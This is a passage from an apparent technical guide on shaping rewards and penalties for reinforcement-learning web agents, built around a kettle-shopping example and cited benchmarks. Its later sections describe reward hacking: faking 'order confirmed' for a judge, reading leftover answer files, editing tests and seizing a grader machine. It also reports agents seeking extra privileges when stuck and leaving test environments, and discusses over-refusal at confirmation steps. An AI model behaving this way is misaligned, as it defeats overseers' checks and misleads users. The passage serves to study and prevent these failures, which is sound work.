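In the last row, a success also loses the 0.10 for its first 10 steps, so it earns 0.60. A failure is not penalized however long it takes, so trying is always worthwhile, but failed rollouts no longer discourage errors. Penalizing unused steps is suitable only if the agent had no good reason to stop. An agent that correctly reports that no suitable kettle is in stock should be exempt.

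A step limit also saves time without creating this problem, because the agent loses no reward by using the steps it has. Shorter limits raised success in Bai and colleagues' experiment.

Giving up can also be the right decision. If each step really is as bad for the user as losing a hundredth of the kettle's value to them, an agent with little chance of success should stop. But the 0.01 step penalty in most rewards is only a training aid, and nobody has measured how bad a step is for the user.

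### A bonus for fewer rounds

Rewarding speed can lower the success rate, even when only successful rollouts can earn the speed bonus. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards for a 4-billion-parameter model working on a command line. Success earned 1 and failure −1. A successful run could also earn a round bonus of up to 1 for using fewer of its 20 rounds, a latency bonus of up to 0.1 for taking less time, or both. An invalid command reduced the reward by 0.05, at most once per run.

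The middle columns show each model at the checkpoint that the researchers selected, and the last shows it after 1,000 training steps.

| Reward | Success within 5 rounds | Success within 20 rounds | Success within 20 rounds, after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| With latency bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 63% | 87% | 79% |

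The round bonus made the agent much faster at first, but late success fell from 83% to 75%. Normann and colleagues think the bonus taught it a shortcut, because it often tried familiar solutions before checking whether they fitted. An agent shopping for a kettle might similarly buy the first cheap one without checking its capacity.

Each figure comes from 100 test runs, so a gap of 8 points has a standard error of nearly 6. The result is more credible because adding the round bonus to the latency bonus also lowered late success by 8 points, from 87% to 79%. The round bonus was worth up to ten times as much as the latency bonus, and Normann and colleagues didn't try other weights, so the comparison doesn't show that time is a better measure than rounds.

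### RLVP and the inaction trap

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, July 2026) makes the most detailed case for penalties. Li and Shi argue that a program can usually recognise a bad move, such as repeating a request that was just refused, but can't reliably tell whether an agent is making progress, so designers should put most of their checks into penalties. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an assistant for phone calls and customer service, so the work bears on its product. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers' spoken direction. The experiments covered shell commands, simulated customer service, theorem proving and software repair, but not websites.

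Their method adds a rule engine to the success reward. Before each action takes effect, a program checks the current state and the proposed action. It deducts λ if the action breaks a rule and adds β if the action meets an obligation. In the kettle task, it might deduct λ for resubmitting a refused form unchanged and add β for filling in the field named in the error message. Training applies these amounts to the text of the action concerned and normalises them separately from the success reward, so the penalty for a failed click doesn't also discourage the good search that came before it. When Li and Shi added the amounts to the rollout's total reward instead, training took about twice as many episodes.

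Li and Shi give four design rules:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can verify, never a lack of progress, since an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps at all.
2. Keep the success reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes tries the correct alternative early in training, if necessary by showing it a few demonstrations, and choose targets that are hard to game.

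The second rule addresses what they call the inaction trap. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs that a program checks step by step. When they only penalized rejected steps, without rewarding success, the model's success rate fell to nearly zero in all three runs, because it could most reliably avoid rejections by attempting no steps. Adding a reward for progress prevented this in one run, but the other two still collapsed. Three reward designs without penalties worked in every run. A rejected proof step resembles a rejected form, so this is the closest evidence of how penalizing each error might affect a web agent.

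The trap can also appear when a rule doesn't match the task. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before acting led the agent to avoid risky actions altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policy prevented this, but on average they did no better than rewarding success alone.

Their main result comes from TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, where they trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each reward.

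| Measure | Success and penalties | Success only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Success rate | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |

The penalties cut violations by more than 80%, and the agent didn't become passive. The difference in success rate was smaller than the variation between runs. But both agents failed about nine times in ten, so the experiment can't show whether penalties would hinder an agent that usually succeeds. Li and Shi acknowledge this limitation.

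A penalty can improve an agent's habits without enabling it to finish the task. Another experiment penalised a software-repair model with 8 billion parameters for rerunning failed commands, a typical loop. The model learned to repeat its errors less and test its changes more, but it still repaired almost nothing.

The first design rule conflicts with Dupty and colleagues' method, which penalizes steps that reveal nothing new. Their agents still improved, which suggests that such a penalty can work as long as the success reward gives the agent a reason to continue. On a large shopping site, however, an agent can avoid the penalty indefinitely by opening one new product page after another.

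### Reducing repeats without a charge

The "repetition penalty" that Bai and colleagues describe for web agents is the filter from an earlier section, which removes from the training data any step that leaves the screen unchanged. It doesn't deduct any reward. Failed rollouts were already excluded from the data, so an agent can't gain by giving up. If a slow page makes a good click look useless, training loses one example but doesn't discourage the click. Peak success was 34.5% with the filter and 33.0% without it, a gap about the size of the standard error for a test of 1,167 tasks. Ordinary training had already removed much of the repetition.

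Training can also show the agent what to do instead of looping. Chen and colleagues pair each looping action with the first later action in the same run that breaks the loop, then train the model to prefer the later one. This needs no success check and works even on failed runs. It cut the share of looping runs to 6.1%, while a penalty for each looping step in group-relative training cut it only to 15.0%. When repeated calls were simply blocked, the model still proposed repeated calls in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block.

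Filtering is the safer way to start on the kettle task. If attempts usually last 30 steps and the agent succeeds in 5% of them, even a step penalty of 0.01 means it gets a higher expected reward by giving up immediately. If the agent expects three bursts, giving up is better when its success rate is below 15% with the burst penalty alone, or below about 45% with both penalties. The team can therefore add the burst penalty once the agent succeeds in perhaps a quarter of attempts. It can leave out the step penalty because the 30-step limit already bounds the time. If failed rollouts then get shorter because the agent chooses to stop, the burst penalty is too high.

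## Handling risky actions with penalties and hard limits

An agent that orders the wrong kettle spends the customer's money, which is more serious than wasting a step on a failed click. Before setting a penalty for a risky action, the team has to decide whether to allow it at all.

### Undoing, affected people and permission

How an action should be treated depends on whether anyone can undo it, whom it affects, and whether the user authorised it. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses the first two criteria to sort actions on 193 real websites into three classes. Safe actions, such as following a link or typing a review without posting it, have no lasting effect. Low-risk actions, such as adding an item to a cart, are reversible and affect only the user. High-risk actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account, are hard to reverse, may affect other people, or have legal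 or financial consequences.

"Reversible" needs a stricter definition than it usually gets. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Posting a review and then deleting it fails the last condition because people may already have read it. The paper's scale runs from R0, for actions that only read, to R4, for anything disclosed to outsiders and any action the rules don't cover.

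These classes still involve judgement. Sufi, with AI help, reviewed 148 draft ratings of software tools, agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the others as riskier. Some of the disagreements were about whether to count people who might have noticed a change. A team should settle such questions in writing before it attaches rewards to the classes.

Permission to take a risky action has to come from the user. The method in *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), which studies misleading web pages, accepts an authorisation only if it can quote the words in the user's instruction that grant it. The page can clarify what the instruction refers to, but can't add permissions. The method also counts commitments that an agent makes by leaving a preselected option in place.

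| Action in the test shop | Can the customer undo it? | Who is affected? | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the right kettle in the cart | Yes, at once | Customer | Yes |
| Order the right kettle | Only with the shop's help | Customer and shop | Yes |
| Order a 1.2-litre kettle | Only with the shop's help | Customer and shop | No |
| Leave a newsletter box ticked | Only partly, since the shop already has the consent | Customer | No |
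| Delete a saved payment card | Only by entering the details again | Customer | No |
| Post a review | No, once someone has read it | Customer and readers | No |

The two kettle orders are equally hard to undo and differ only in the instruction the agent was given. Penalizing every order would therefore punish the agent even when its task is to place one.

### Recognising an action from the request

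Button text is a poor guide to what a click does. "Continue" may open another page or place an order, and some buttons have only an icon. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tries several routes through a site, so it needs to know which steps it can undo. Before a click, the agent uses the element's type and label to guess whether the step can be undone. Afterwards, it checks the request the browser sent to the server. A GET request normally just fetches a page, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something.

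The request type is only a hint, since some sites use POST for searches and some unsubscribe links use GET. A check after the click comes too late to stop the action.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more specific test that works before the request reaches the server. Its 153 tasks, such as making purchases and booking appointments, run on 144 live websites. For each task, a person first completes the steps and records the address, method and required fields of the request that would commit the action. The browser then blocks any matching request from the agent. In the human runs, this blocked every committing request without blocking ordinary navigation. An agent could still place the order through a different request, because the browser blocks only requests that match the one the person identified.

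In the test shop, a rule engine like the one Li and Shi use can do this more thoroughly. An order request lists the products, quantities and delivery address, so a warranty added by a pre-ticked box appears in it even if the agent never clicked the box. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) includes a similar rule in the agent's instructions, which tell it to check before ordering that the cart contains only what the user requested. The rule engine can enforce this even if the agent skips the check.

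A model that predicts an action's risk from the page is a weaker substitute. In WebGuard's tests, leading 2025 models classified fewer than 60% of actions correctly and identified fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on WebGuard's data raised its recall of high-risk actions from 20% to 76%, so it still missed about one in four.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose the shop requires the agent to ask the customer for confirmation before paying. Agents that ask succeed in 40% of attempts, because they often mishandle the exchange, while agents that skip the question succeed in 95%. With a penalty of 0.5 for skipping, the average rewards are:

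- asking first: 0.40
- skipping: 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45

Training therefore favours breaking the rule every time, despite the penalty. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed 0.55, the gain in success from breaking the rule. If the rule engine misses one violation in five, the penalty has to exceed 0.55 / 0.8, or about 0.69.

The penalty needed to deter violations also changes as the agent learns. With a terminal reward of 1 and no other rewards, breaking the rule can never gain the agent more than 1, so a penalty above 1 is always enough if the engine catches every violation. However, a penalty that large also makes the agent avoid situations in which it can't tell whether the rule applies.

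Li and Shi provide some evidence that penalties can make agents follow rules almost all the time. On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on success broke rules in nearly every episode. With penalties added, they broke rules in almost no episodes, and success stayed high. But task success did not depend on following these rules, such as reading a record before changing it. The agents therefore had little to gain by breaking them, unlike the agent that skips confirmation.

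The full method also removes the penalty once the agent complies. That is reasonable for a habit that has no effect on success. With the confirmation rule, however, the agent would still gain by skipping confirmation and would no longer be penalized for it.

### Alternatives to a fixed price

The simplest alternative is to count success only if the rollout contains no violation:

reward = S × (1 if there are no violations, otherwise 0)

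If a violation sets the reward to 0, a rollout that skips the confirmation earns nothing, however much skipping it helps with the task. But a failed rollout earns 0 with or without a violation, so the reward doesn't discourage violations in those rollouts. Successes also become rarer, which leaves more groups in which every rollout fails.

Constrained optimisation sets a limit on violations and lets training find the price. With R for the task reward, C for the number of violations in a rollout and d for the permitted average, the problem is to maximise the average R while keeping the average C at or below d. The usual method combines them using a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

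L = average R − λ(average C − d)

The agent is trained to increase L. After each batch, a second update adjusts the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + k(average C − d))

The constant k sets how fast the penalty λ changes. Suppose λ starts at 0.5, k is 0.1 and the limit is one violation per 100 rollouts (d = 0.01). While the agent always skips the confirmation, each update adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.099 to λ. After one update λ is about 0.60, and asking first becomes the better choice. If the agent then always asks, λ falls by 0.001 per update, and after about 50 updates skipping earns more reward again. A real agent changes more gradually, but its violation rate can still swing above and below the limit. The method also controls only the average rate, so it permits some violations. That may be acceptable for unnecessary messages but not for payments.

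Ending the rollout at the first violation works better for a forbidden order than for a burst of errors. The kettle check can't pass after a forbidden order, so stopping there gives up no chance of passing.

When an action is blocked, the environment refuses the request and the order never reaches the shop. The block must not depend on the hidden answer. If it refused every order except the one for the right kettle, the agent could try each kettle until an order went through. The block should instead use rules that will also apply after training, such as one order only, no add-ons and delivery to the home address. Each refused attempt should count as a violation. Otherwise the agent loses little by trying, and on a site without the block the order would go through.

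The table compares the average rewards in the confirmation example.

| Design | Agent asks first | Agent skips the question |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Multiplier after one update | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Success counts only without violations | 0.40 | 0 |
| Violation ends the rollout with a total of 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Environment blocks payment until the agent asks | 0.40 | Payment impossible |

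### The price of a forbidden order

In the kettle task, an order is forbidden if its products, quantity or address differ from those in the instruction. Suppose the reward combines parts from earlier sections: 1 for success, 0.25 times the final Φ, and a penalty of 0.05 per error burst, up to 0.15. Without a further rule, ordering the right kettle with a descaling kit would earn 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175.

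When a forbidden order ends a rollout, the total should be lower than any an agent can reach without such an order. The lowest total from error bursts is −0.15, so the team fixes the total for a forbidden order at −0.20, which replaces everything else the rollout has earned or lost. If the team reset the total to 0 instead, an agent with two error bursts and no progress could raise its total from −0.10 to 0 by ordering any product.

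The figure also determines how sure the agent should be before it orders. Suppose an agent is at checkout with one kettle in the cart, the home address chosen and no error bursts, and the kettle is the right one with probability p.

| Choice | Right kettle | Wrong kettle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order it | 1.25 | −0.20 | 1.25p − 0.20(1 − p) |
| Stop | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175p |

Ordering is better when 1.075p > 0.20(1 − p), so p must be above 0.20 / 1.275, or about 16%. If a forbidden order set the total to −1 instead, the threshold would be 1 / 2.075, or about 48%.

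With a total of −0.20, the agent should order even if it expects to be wrong four times out of five. Customers would not want that, but it may be useful in a test shop, where wrong orders do no harm and the agent needs practice buying. To make the agent wait until it is 80% sure, the total would have to be −4.3. An inexperienced agent is rarely that sure, so it would learn to stop at checkout. The team can start with −0.20 and lower the total as the agent improves, while relying on blocks and confirmations to protect real customers.

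Because the total is fixed, an agent that already has −0.10 in burst penalties loses only another 0.10 by placing a forbidden order, which lowers its threshold to about 9%. Subtracting burst penalties from the −0.20 as well would keep the threshold at 16%, but the total would then vary between forbidden orders.

### Web agents measured under rules

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced "completion under policy", which counts a task only if the agent completes it without breaking any rule. Its 375 tasks use a code-hosting site, a shop's administration pages and customer-management software, with 3,057 rules in total. Some rules require the user's consent before a deletion, and others forbid irreversible actions or invented data. Three agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% within the rules. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore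 involved a violation.

Compliant completion fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with more than five, while raw completion hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents lack robust ways to handle several constraints at once. But having more rules to break could explain much of the drop. If an agent kept each rule in 75% of completed tasks, independently of the others, a raw completion rate of 24.3% would give a compliant completion rate of about 5.8% on tasks with five rules.

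The WebVoyager agent completed 12.8% of tasks overall and 10.3% within the rules. Levy and colleagues attribute this small gap to the agent rarely getting far enough for the rules to apply, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean an agent is careful.

Three 2026 papers tested newer models. *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues) ran GPT-5.4-mini on part of the same benchmark, with and without a library of procedures learned from earlier attempts. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. *OSGuard* added hazards to desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete. The last column below is the share of completed tasks in which the agent broke a rule or acted unsafely.

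| Test | Completed | Completed within the rules | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues, three GPT-4o agents | 24.3% | 15.0% | 38% |
| Chen and colleagues, without learned procedures | 17.5% | 14.2% | 19% |
| Chen and colleagues, with SkillHarness | 38.9% | 31.3% | 20% |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 11 models | 89.2% | 77.8% | 13% |
| *OSGuard*, no guardrail | 100% | 62.2% | 38% |

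The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks and rules differ, and because Levy and colleagues counted a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. Within the SkillHarness experiment, though, the learned procedures more than doubled completion, while the overall share of violations barely changed. The share fell from 75% to 25% in the customer-management software but rose from zero to 15% on the code-hosting site.

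Chen and colleagues also show that an agent can learn to break rules when it learns only from success. An older method that learns procedures only from successful rollouts produced 16, of which 12 broke the benchmark's rules. SkillHarness also learns from failures and past violations, and only 1 of its 46 procedures broke a rule. This was not reinforcement learning, but a reward based only on success has the same problem because it does not penalize rule violations.

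Unclear instructions account for many of the violations in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. When a request could refer to two emails, for example, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of cases. On tasks with clear instructions, only 4.1% of completed runs included an unauthorised change. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of all runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

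Agents also commit violations when they run into obstacles. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes tried to gain extra privileges when stuck on long computer tasks, instead of asking the user for help. An agent rewarded only for completing the task has no incentive to ask for help.

### Agents that stop too soon

Safeguards can also keep an agent from completing its task. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, an instruction to confirm before acting cut violations by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered goal completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. In *OSGuard*, a second model that checked each action made one unsafe run safe and halted another, but also halted a run that had previously succeeded. The share of runs completed safely stayed at 62.2%. That figure corresponds to only 45 runs, too few to show whether a better guardrail would help.

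Some agents hesitate even without such a guardrail. In ClawBench, six of the eight models often failed at the final confirmation step, reaching the "submit" or "place order" button but not pressing it. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. Sites that blocked automated browsers caused other failures, so excessive caution explains only part of the low score.

Penalties can teach this hesitation. Suppose one kettle rollout in a group of 8 places a forbidden order and receives −0.20, while the other seven stop with nothing in the cart and receive 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −2.65 for the order and +0.38 for each of the others, so training reinforces seven rollouts that achieved nothing. Changing the penalty to −1 leaves these advantages the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. With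 the −0.20 penalty, subtracting only the mean gives −0.175 and +0.025, which reinforces inaction much less.

An evaluation should therefore give no credit for merely avoiding violations. *Ghost in the Context* (2026), which tests whether agents keep to their policies, counts a task as safely completed only if the agent takes the expected safe action and no unsafe one, so doing nothing or refusing unnecessarily doesn't count. Asking for approval can be the expected action when the agent lacks permission.

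*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) compares paired versions of a task that differ in one fact, such as whether an approval exists. For the kettle task, the team could add a rule that purchases need the customer's approval, then make two copies of the shop, only one of which has the approval in its records. The agent should order if the approval is there and ask if it isn't. An agent that never orders avoids every violation but fails the copy with the approval, while one that always orders fails the copy without it.

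The simulated customer also has to be able to refuse. In ST-WebAgentBench, a program approves every request, and the benchmark checks only whether the agent's message resembles the required wording. This is enough to measure whether agents ask for approval, but an agent trained this way could learn to send the message and continue without reading the answer.

Too many questions also burden the user. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ordinary tasks and found that a rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per run. For the kettle task, one question that states the product, total price and address just before payment is enough.

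### Why training belongs on resettable copies

An agent learns from a penalty only by sometimes triggering it. WebGym ran 1,800 rollouts in half an hour. At that speed, an agent that placed a forbidden order in 1% of rollouts on a live shop would make 18 wrong purchases from real sellers every half hour. In a test shop, the team can undo the orders by restoring the saved database.

Blocking the final request makes live websites safer to use, but it doesn't work for every task. ClawBench excludes tasks in which an earlier step has an irreversible effect, or in which no single request can be blocked to prevent the harm. When a purchase is blocked, the agent also never reaches the confirmation page or practises correcting a mistake there, and the team has no order record to check. This is acceptable in an evaluation that compares the blocked request with a correct one, but it leaves gaps in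 training.

Going back in the browser can restore an earlier page but does not undo changes to the records behind it, so it cannot replace a reset. After an action that changes those records, WebOperator therefore discards all the earlier states it had planned to return to and restarts its search from the current state.

Each rollout also needs its own copy of the shop. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved file could erase changes that someone else had made since. Similarly, if eight agents shared a database, resetting it when one finished would delete the other seven agents' orders. Without a reset, one agent's changes could affect the others, as the altered WorkArena homepage did. The copies should not be connected to real payment or email services or the wider internet, since agents have sometimes left their test environments.

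## How agents exploit shaped rewards

Blocks and penalties deal with harm that the team can name in advance, but proxy exploitation is harder to foresee. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because over thousands of rollouts an agent will sometimes find a flaw in the reward by chance, and training reinforces whatever behavior scored well.

The remedy depends on which part of the reward the agent exploits, so the table sorts the cases that way.

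| Exploit | Part attacked | Example in the kettle task |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting a repeatable bonus | A reward for an event that can happen again | Opening product after product because each page earns 0.02 |
| Meeting markers without the task | Progress markers | Filling the cart, choosing the home address and stopping |
| Pleasing a model judge | The judge's verdict | Writing "order confirmed" when no order exists |
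| Over-optimising a learned progress model | The model's estimate of Φ | Heading for a checkout page that the model rates as nearly finished, whatever is in the cart |
| Interfering with the checker | The program, files or records behind the success check | Finding a leftover file that names the expected kettle |

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two groups. In the first, the agent follows the scoring rules, but the rules reward the wrong thing. In the second, the rules may be reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. Changing the reward fixes the first kind, and repairing the environment fixes the second. Some cases belong to both groups. For example, the WorkArena agent was able to edit its homepage because the environment allowed it, and the reward didn't take the edit into account.

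### Collecting a repeatable bonus

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

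Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give a small example of how an agent can exploit a progress bonus. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and a step toward the goal adds 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. Without a time limit, the agent can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive by also subtracting 3 for a step away from the goal, so the same loop loses 2.

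OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

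DeepMind (2020) attributes the result to a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That fits the theorem, but OpenAI describes the case slightly differently. The game did not directly reward progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The points were therefore a substitute for a success check, and making them potential-based would not have supplied the missing reward for finishing. A web team makes the same mistake if it rewards an agent for the number of products it compares but does not check the purchase.

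### Bonuses written by a language model

Language models asked for reward code also write bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly. In the grid-world study by Wang, Tang and colleagues, one function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step in the key-and-door task. The agent walked in circles and collected a high total reward, but succeeded in only about 5% of attempts.

A bonus of 0.02 for each product page would create a similar problem in the kettle task. An agent would earn 0.6 by opening 30 pages, while one that succeeds in 5% of serious attempts would average 0.05 from the success check.

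The researchers call this failure reward flooding. The other common failure was code that used the simulator incorrectly, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Bonuses too small to matter were rarer. The quality of the code varied widely. Agents trained with reward code written in a single attempt averaged 58.3% success on the key-and-door task, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points across ten runs. When the researchers trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation, with a confidence interval from 66% to 100%.

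To repair bad reward functions, the researchers ran a short training test and gave the language model the results with a diagnosis. For example, a mean shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning about reward hacking. On a harder task with a corridor of rooms, the success rate rose from 31.2% to 86.7%.

Most of that gain may have come from general advice. When the model received only the numbers from the test run, success on the corridor task was 11.5%. Adding a fixed list of common failures, but no diagnosis of the current failure, raised it to 70.7%. The researchers also gave three language models the list and a full description of the simulator before their first attempt. Revision then brought no gain that remained statistically significant after correction in any of six comparisons.

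The warning did harm on simulated running and hopping tasks, which have no pass or fail. Their success rate was always recorded as zero, so the warning appeared in every round and the language model removed useful shaping. A web team that uses a similar warning needs a working success check first.

### Meeting markers without doing the task

An agent may find an easier way to meet a progress marker than doing the task. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faults in computer systems, gives the example of an agent that deliberately makes a temporary recovery instead of a lasting repair to pass the checks. If a check tests only whether a service is running, restarting the service can pass it even though the fault will soon stop the service again.

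Purchases can be temporary too. Suppose the test shop accepts an order paid for with an expired card and cancels it overnight. The correct-order marker and all five conditions of the success check hold when the rollout ends, but the customer will never receive a kettle. The team can prevent this by requiring an accepted payment.

The slow strategy, which stops at the checkout with Φ = 0.7, actually meets the progress markers, so stricter queries would not help against it. The problem is how the reward function converts progress into reward.

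### Pleasing a model judge

A judge reads text that the agent writes, so the agent can raise its score by changing that text without improving the outcome. Training raises the judge error rates given in earlier sections if the agent learns which kinds of text cause errors.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for office work, reports reward hacking in computer-generated tasks. Some tasks required the agent to interpret images through an outside service that it could not access. The agent could still invent a plausible answer, and the reward counted it as progress. The developers concluded that preventing reward hacking includes checking whether tasks are possible.

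If a kettle's capacity appeared only in a photograph and the kettle agent could not view images, it might still write "this kettle holds 1.7 litres". A judge that receives only the agent's notes could not tell that this was a guess, so training would favour confident guesses over admitting that the capacity is unknown.

Rewarding intermediate steps gives the agent more opportunities to exploit the reward. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can learn to use the transition words and logical markers of rigorous reasoning without doing the reasoning. Similarly, a shopping agent might write that it has compared all the kettles after opening only one product page.

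### Over-optimising a learned progress model

A learned progress model can be accurate on the rollouts it was trained on and still mislead the agent later. As the agent changes, it reaches pages and situations that were rare in the model's training data. The model will score some of these too high, and training will steer the agent toward those.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its ratings. They then trained a language model to score well on a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the second curve with this formula:

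true score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point, and the constants a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the true score peaks at d = 4.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 12.2. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but the true score still declined.

The experiment used single written answers, and its "true" score came from another model. According to Yang and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues later proved that true performance also rises and then falls when a system uses a proxy to choose among a model's answers, and proposed a method for finding when to stop. Yang and colleagues also describe two changes to the reward model itself. Cooper keeps training the reward model alongside the agent, so the agent's target isn't fixed. PURM estimates a range of possible rewards instead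 of a single number, which shows where the reward model is unsure.

Cheng and colleagues, also cited in the survey, found that adding up step scores was a main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. If a judge scores a direct purchase at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 over four steps, and a rambling rollout at 0.5 on each of ten steps, the rambling rollout gets the higher total, 5.0 against 3.5.

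| Rollout | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase in 4 steps | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Rambling rollout of 10 steps | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Summing the judge's step scores rewards padding because every extra step adds to the total. Cheng and colleagues instead value each point in a rollout by the lowest score still to come, so padding cannot raise the value. However, if the judge underrates one step, an otherwise good rollout can receive a low value. MiRA rewards the change in estimated progress, which also removes the incentive to pad, but the agent can still gain by ending on a page that the progress model overrates.

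### Interfering with the checker

In the remaining cases, the agent exploits the checking system or answers left within its reach. *Maco-RL* (2026) found that models earned rewards on software tasks by retrieving the correct fix from the project's version history or copying a working implementation from another folder. The developers removed the old versions and spare copies. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, so that an agent's changes to them could not affect the result.

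During training, the *Occamy-1.0* agents could recover answers from grading files that became available too early or from public websites that held the source data. In an early version of an *Incident-Arena* task, a flaw in the environment let an agent gain control of the machine that ran the grader.

An agent can find such weaknesses without looking for them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents ordinary work in a file system, with instructions that do not mention evaluation. While exploring, agents may come across a scoring script, a file of task details or the program that reads their output. In a test shop, the equivalents would include a page that lists the expected product, a control panel for resetting the database or an administration page left open.

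An agent that reads the answer can be harder to catch than one that changes the records. If the agent finds the expected product's number in a leftover file and orders that kettle, all five conditions hold and the records look correct. Its failure to compare prices or capacities can be seen only in the log. The agent would have learned nothing useful for a real shop, where no such file exists.

### When a proxy can be hacked

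Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a precise definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy prefers one and the true reward prefers the other. In symbols, with J for the average return of a policy,

J proxy(A) > J proxy(B), but J true(A) < J true(B)

The kettle reward meets this definition if it keeps a quarter of the final potential. An agent then earns more reward on average by working slowly and never buying anything than by working quickly and succeeding in 5% of attempts.

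"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy's average return while lowering the true one. It proves that if an agent may choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This is because a policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the two rewards rank policies differently and neither treats them all as equal, some small change in those frequencies raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. An agent that can act at random can make that change by adjusting its action probabilities.

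Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero passes this test, but almost any other addition fails, including a step cost of 0.01. The definition is strict enough to count a reversal between two poor policies that training would never reach, so an agent will not necessarily hack a hackable reward. The result rules out a general guarantee for approximate rewards, but it does not identify which of them will cause problems. A proxy can be both useful and safe if the agent can choose only from a limited set of policies.

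### Do more capable agents exploit more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's capabilities affect its behavior under flawed rewards. They built four environments with such rewards, covering traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. They varied the size of the agent's network, its training time, how finely it could act and how accurate its observations were. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

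In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The aim was to minimise average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with smaller neural networks merged, while those with larger ones stopped on the slip road, which left one car stuck but kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast. The behaviour changed abruptly as network size increased, so tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning.

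The finding comes from small, specialised networks and does not mean that every flaw becomes worse with scale. A more capable web agent also succeeds more often, which reduces the relative value of a consolation reward. Greater ability does harm when it lets the agent find a loophole that earns more than the task itself.

### Do dense rewards invite more exploitation?

Yang and colleagues argue that every added shaping term gives the agent something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer ways to do it. Others instead expect rewards for intermediate work to leave an agent less room to cheat.

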